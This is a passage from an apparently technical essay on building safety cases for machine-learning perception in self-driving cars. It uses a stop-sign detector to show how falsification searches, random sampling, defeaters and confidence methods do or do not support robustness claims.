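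A manufacturer has better data, since it can count miles, driver interventions and near misses across its fleet. Suppose its cars approach a million stop signs and stop at every one without the driver stepping in. If the approaches are independent, the failure rate is at most 3 in a million with 95% confidence, for the mix of roads, weather and cameras in that fleet. But if one car in 10,000 has a bent bracket that tilts its camera, only about 100 of those approaches involved a tilted camera, and the same record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3% for those cars.

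## What the test results support in a safety argument

A manufacturer defending the stop-sign claim can collect falsification search results, proofs, random samples, simulated drives and fleet records. It then has to explain in the safety case how much each one supports the claim. Published guidance covers robustness requirements and test data in detail but offers little help with a search that finds no counterexample.

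### Guidance for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while a machine-learning component is in development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using the example of a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

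Paterson and colleagues combine these into one performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Their robustness requirement is that the detector must keep that score over a table of conditions. The table has four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations.

Domain experts choose the conditions and their ranges, and the safety case has to justify the choice. None of the conditions in the table describes a tilted or replaced camera, so a team that copied it would not test the stop-sign claim. The score is also an average, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss every sign at one camera angle.

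Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not specify how to find the full range of degraded conditions. Their list of camera problems includes misalignment, vibration of the mounting and a sensor that has moved, but each has only two states, normal and not normal, so someone still has to supply the number of degrees of misalignment. They also want each requirement to state both the performance and the conditions, as the stop-sign claim does with its 2 degrees and 3%.

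Paterson and colleagues want people outside the development team to gather the verification images with an "adversarial mindset". These images should include the extremes of each range and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A falsification search is well suited to finding such cases, but a test set full of hard cases does not directly measure how often the detector fails on the road.

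AMLAS would allow a search that finds no counterexamples as a test result, but the safety case must also include an argument that the test data and test platform are adequate. Paterson and colleagues give no rule for how many queries are enough or how to recognise a weak search. They recommend formal verification as a supplement but acknowledge that it does not scale to many of the networks used in industry.

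In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same detector. Hawkins says verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, and "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". To design the tests, developers analyse the requirements, divide inputs into classes that should behave alike, check boundary values and guess likely errors from experience.

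Checking boundary values would cover the 16 combinations of extreme settings that GeoRobust never queries. Dividing inputs into classes is riskier for images because it relies on a form of the smoothness assumption, that one rotation represents its neighbours.

Counterexamples have a clear use under ISO/PAS 8800. If they show that the detector meets its requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. A search that finds no counterexamples has no equivalent use under the standard, although it could increase confidence that unintended properties are absent. Hawkins gives no way to measure that increase.

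The BSI example also shows that a tested range may not directly describe road conditions. The chosen model kept its required score at haze settings up to 0.5, with haze used as a stand-in for fog. Someone has to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility before this result can support a claim about driving.

### Two published approaches for perception

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The paper publishes the complete safety case for the system's machine-learning component, including all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. It adapts the performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings.

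One requirement allows SMIRK to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Another requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences taken over half a second, SMIRK miss each pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. If misses were independent and occurred 7% of the time, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more. The miss rate would have to be about 3% or lower to meet the sequence requirement. A safety case for stop-sign detection could use the same kind of requirement to limit consecutive misses.

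Borg and colleagues took their test evidence from systematic grids of scenarios. They consider grids a necessary starting point and suggest adaptive search as a complement for finding weaknesses and guiding changes. Under this approach, a search that finds no weaknesses does not count as evidence of safety. Readers can also see exactly which settings a grid covered.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from crashes and work down to individual images. They set an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divide it among hazards like a budget. The limit for one hazard must be at least

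exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the dangerous situation occurs, the misperception rate is how often perception fails in that situation, and the crash rate is how often such a failure ends in a crash. The misperception rate is then split by conditions such as lighting or rain. Suppose 5% of approaches to stop signs happen in low sun, and the detector misses 2% of signs in low sun and 0.01% otherwise. The overall miss rate is about 0.11%, and more than 90% of the misses happen in low sun.

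They suggest listing the conditions with CV-HAZOP, which uses guide words to work through the ways a computer-vision process can go wrong. Data on how often each condition occurs can come from weather bureaus or vehicle sales statistics. They also warn against treating misses as independent when one lasting cause produces them all. Their example is a car with an unusually reflective surface, and the same warning applies to a bent bracket.

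Each misperception rate comes from a representative sample of N images. If a share m of them contains the error, the upper limit is

m + z × √(m(1 − m)/N)

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. This approximation fails for a test without errors. If m is zero, the limit is zero, even for a sample of 50 images. An exact calculation gives about 0.5% for 1,000 passes.

The queries in a DIRECT search are not such a sample, so a search that finds no counterexample adds nothing to this calculation. A counterexample can still be valuable because it may reveal a condition missing from the list.

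### The stop-sign argument with invented figures

Suppose a manufacturer independently draws 10,000 daylight images from the operational design domain, each of a different stop sign 10 to 60 m away. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the detector finds the sign in every unaltered image. A search with 3,000 queries per image then finds a harmful change within the parameter range for 180 images, excluding failures that reviewers discarded because they were caused by wrong labels or black corners. All figures in this example are invented.

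These counterexamples refute the original claim, so the manufacturer needs a narrower one, which the table breaks into parts.

| Subclaim | Invented evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in service stay within the parameter range | Workshops measure 3,000 randomly chosen cars and find none outside it | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of cars are outside it |
| The test images represent the signs that cars meet | 10,000 independent draws, one per sign | The measured rates apply to those signs |
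| The detector withstands the worst change | The search breaks 180 images | At least about 1.6% of such images are not robust |
| The detector withstands changes as they occur in service | One random change per image, drawn from the workshop measurements, causes 12 misses | With 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.2% |

The search found a change that caused a failure in 1.8% of the images, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.1%. This interval estimates the share of all such images in which this search would find a failure at this budget. The share in which some change in the range would cause a failure must be at least as large, so the result supports 1.6% as a lower limit on the share of images that are not robust. But 2.1% isn't an upper limit, because the search may have missed failures.

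For the other 9,820 images, the safety case can include only the claim that this search found no counterexample within this budget. It would therefore be wrong to report that the detector is robust on 98.2% of images.

The random changes support an upper limit on the miss rate: "With 95% confidence, the detector misses at most 0.2% of stop signs in single daylight images, given the camera misalignments measured in service." The safety case can make this claim and list the 180 counterexamples beside it as known weaknesses. The two figures don't conflict, because most misalignments in service cause no miss, even in an image where the worst one would.

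A reader also needs reasons to trust the miss rates. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence in it. The miss rates would go in the risk argument, and evidence that the search works, such as its record on known failures, would go in the confidence argument.

### Answering the defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of defeater in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Each of the 180 counterexamples rebuts the original claim. The objection that the search was too shallow undercuts the evidence from the other 9,820 images without showing that any of them is fragile.

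| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The range is too narrow | Misalignment measured on cars in service, and a further search out to 4 degrees and 6% |
| The search was too shallow | Its success rate on planted faults, and the results of a different search method |
| The detector does not respond smoothly | Random sampling, planted faults with abrupt edges, and a slope limit derived from the weights |
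| The images are unrepresentative | A documented sampling plan, a comparison with fleet records, and photographs from cameras that the tester has actually tilted |
| The model has changed since the test | A match between the tested and installed software, and a repeat test after every change |
| The model was trained on the test | New images that the developers have never seen |

Planted faults are the most direct check on the search. Without access to the detector's weights, the tester can wrap it in a few lines of code that remove the stop sign from its output whenever the change falls inside a chosen region. In some cases the code also lowers the detection score gradually around the region, and in others it leaves the score outside the region unchanged.

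If every planted region fills 0.01% of the parameter range, the search finds 85 of 100 faults with gradual edges and 15 of 100 with abrupt ones, while 3,000 random draws would find about 26 of 100 of either kind. The search is therefore good at finding failures that the score leads it to, but worse than random sampling at finding the others.

A second search method can reveal failures that nobody planted. Borg and colleagues used capture-recapture when several reviewers inspected SMIRK's requirements. If reviewers work independently, the overlap between the problems they find gives an estimate of how many they all missed.

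The same calculation works for searches. Suppose Bayesian optimisation breaks 170 of the 10,000 images, including 153 of the 180 that the first search broke. Together the searches break 197. If they miss failures independently, the estimated total is 180 × 170/153, or 200, which leaves about three that neither found. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches follow the score and so tend to miss the same abrupt failures. The 197 confirmed failures do not depend on the independence assumption, and the safety case should report those instead of 180.

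Collecting representative images takes more care than the table suggests. Ten thousand consecutive frames from a few drives would not be independent draws, and a sample of daylight images cannot support claims about heavy rain or snow.

The safety argument should list model changes separately, because suppliers often retrain perception components. Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that its structure still applies to a new version, but developers must recheck or recompute the misperception rates. A new compiler or chip can also change the model's outputs. Rerunning the 180 old counterexamples is a quick first check, but it can't replace a new search, since the new version may fail on different inputs.

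The manufacturer also has to record how it answered each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) derives 16 documentation criteria from a review of 46 papers and combines them in a standard form. For the doubt that the search was too shallow, the manufacturer would record the model version, the conditions to which the doubt applies, the planted-fault results and their limits, the remaining risk, and what should reopen the question, such as a new version of the detector. Gohar and colleagues have tried the form on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

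### Can a search that finds nothing raise confidence?

One approach is eliminative argumentation, in which developers list reasons why a claim might be false and become more confident in it as they rule them out. A search that finds no failures can add to this confidence if the tester specifies in advance which doubt it should remove. For example, if all randomly drawn tests pass, that can answer the doubt that the detector fails on more than a stated share of the range.

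A sceptic can object that developers only eliminate the doubts they think of. The number of doubts eliminated is also a poor measure of how probable a claim is, because the one that remains may be the most serious. If a tester has answered five of the six defeaters in the table but the model trained on the test images, the results are still very weak evidence.

The runway experiments by Theau and Ducoffe are a real example of the sceptic's concern. Their gradient search failed, but GeoRobust broke the same system at much smaller roll angles, so anyone who had become more confident after the failed search would have been misled.

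Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework makes the search for defeaters an explicit part of the safety case. As Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. A claim that no harmful change exists can't meet this standard through search alone, because a better search might find one. The claim about a 0.2% miss rate has a better chance of meeting it, since it already allows for some failures.

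Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim over its denial. For a search, that strength depends on how often the search would miss a failure that exists, and the planted faults provide an estimate of this miss rate. If the search detects a fraction d of the images that some change can break, then finding 180 such images implies a total of 180/d.

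| Assumed detection rate, d | Images that some change can break | Still hidden among the 9,820 | Chance that an image is fragile, before and after an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, as for gradual faults | 212 | 32 | 2.1%, then 0.3% |
| 15%, as for abrupt faults | 1,200 | 1,020 | 12.0%, then 10.4% |

An unsuccessful search removes most of the doubt about an image if the higher detection rate applies, but hardly any if the lower one does. The 180 known failures don't show which rate applies to undiscovered failures. Even if nearly all the known failures have gradual edges, this may be because the search is bad at finding other kinds.

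*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares three methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety case. In the first, based on Bayesian networks, the assessor gives each piece of evidence a probability, and software combines these into a probability for the main claim. In the second, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, the assessor gives a judgement and states how firmly they hold it. In the third, Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, the assessor can use verbal levels from "reject" to "certain".

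The Dempster-Shafer method suits a search that found no failures better than a single probability does. An assessor who writes 50% may mean that the evidence for and against is balanced, or that there is hardly any evidence. The method's two ratings let the assessor record that the result looks acceptable but that confidence in this judgement is low.

Critics question whether such calculations are practical. Diemert and Weber quote an earlier review in which Graydon and Holloway found no empirical evidence that the methods they surveyed would scale. Using their own model, Diemert and Weber estimate that an argument of about 350 elements requires an average effort of 13 hours with Certus, 14 with Bayesian networks and 26 with Dempster-Shafer theory.

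These totals rest on assumed times, including five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. Five minutes would not be enough to examine the planted faults, sampling plan and software versions behind a falsification result. More seriously, all three methods require the assessor to decide how much weight to give the unsuccessful search before the calculation begins.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expect many assessors to judge in words whether the remaining doubts are significant. Chen and colleagues likewise list how to measure confidence and manage residual doubt among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Safety cases normally leave some doubts open. Of the six published cases that Diemert and Weber examined, five report between 7 and 37 defeaters that their writers had not fully resolved.

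The most defensible position is that a search that finds no failures can raise confidence, but only about the kinds of failure it has been shown to find. In the example, the manufacturer may argue that few gradual failures remain. It has no comparable evidence about abrupt failures, so it should either sample for them at random or leave that doubt open. If a search's detection rate has not been measured, the safety case should describe the search but not count it as evidence of robustness.

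### Repair, restrict, monitor or accept

Developers have to decide how to respond to counterexamples even when the overall miss rate is low. According to Hawkins, possible responses to a failed test include refining the requirements, changing the design, adding data, and narrowing the conditions in which the system has to work, such as by setting a maximum level of fog. The best choice depends on what the counterexamples have in common, so the tester should first group them by distance, angle and type of scene.

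Developers often repair a failure by retraining the detector, but a stiffer bracket or automatic recalibration may remove the cause more reliably. Retraining can also create new hazards. A detector that learns to recognise tilted signs may start reporting signs that do not exist. In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract the system braking suddenly for something that is not there. After a repair, the tester should therefore measure false detections as well as misses.

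Suppose 110 of the 180 counterexamples show signs more than 50 m away, and 8,000 of the 10,000 images show signs within 50 m. Restricting the claim to 50 m leaves 70 failures in 8,000 images, or 0.9%. At 50 km/h, a car that detects the sign at 50 m instead of 60 m has to brake at 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.6, which is still gentle. But the manufacturer chose the 50 m limit after seeing where the failures were, so 0.9% may be too optimistic. The manufacturer needs to test the restricted claim on a new set of images.

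Run-time monitoring tries to detect when the weakness matters, without removing it. SMIRK has a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike its training data. Such a monitor may not reject a picture tilted by only 1.5 degrees, so a stop-sign system would do better to estimate the camera's angle from lane markings or the horizon. The car could then recalibrate the camera or switch off automated driving. If the monitor misses one tilted camera in 20, those cars still have the original weakness, so the safety case also needs evidence of how reliably the monitor detects tilt.

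Acceptance is sometimes reasonable, as Werling and colleagues argued for BMW's motorway system, but it requires an estimate of the risk. For a bent bracket, the manufacturer should look for the single camera setting that breaks the most images. Suppose that setting breaks 60 of the 10,000 images, or 0.6%, and 0.5% of cars have a camera tilted about that far. If every such miss lasts for the whole approach and one in ten leads to a crash, the calculation by Salay and colleagues gives

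0.005 × 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.000003

This is three crashes per million approaches. The manufacturer can compare this rate with the share of its risk budget set aside for missed stop signs. If that share allows one crash per million approaches, the manufacturer cannot accept the weakness and has to choose another response.

### Why retraining weakens the next test

If developers add the 180 counterexamples to the training data, the retrained detector may pass on all of them, but this shows only that it has learned those images. Suppose the search now finds counterexamples for 3 of the original 10,000 images and 120 of 10,000 new ones. Retraining has reduced the share of images with counterexamples from 1.8% to 1.2%, but measuring it on the original images would give 0.03%. Isaku and colleagues saw this kind of gap with their screw detectors.

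Test images can become less reliable as evidence even if nobody trains on them. If developers compare 20 versions of the detector on the same images and keep the best, they select partly for luck on those images. AMLAS therefore separates the internal test data that developers use to choose a model from the verification data. According to Paterson and colleagues, only a model that the developers consider fit for release should be tested on the verification data.

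The search method can become less informative with repeated use in the same way. A team that retrains a detector against the same search until it finds nothing may have removed the failures, or may only have changed the detector's score so that it no longer guides the search to them. To tell which happened, the tester can repeat the planted-fault test on the retrained detector and run a search that the developers have not used. If the old search finds far fewer failures but the unused search finds as many as before, the detector has become harder to search without becoming safer.

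After a failed verification, the manufacturer needs new images for the next attempt. Even with new images, each additional attempt makes it more likely that a detector that should fail will pass. If each round has a 5% chance of passing such a detector, ten rounds have a 40% chance of passing at least one. The safety case should therefore report every round, including the versions that failed.
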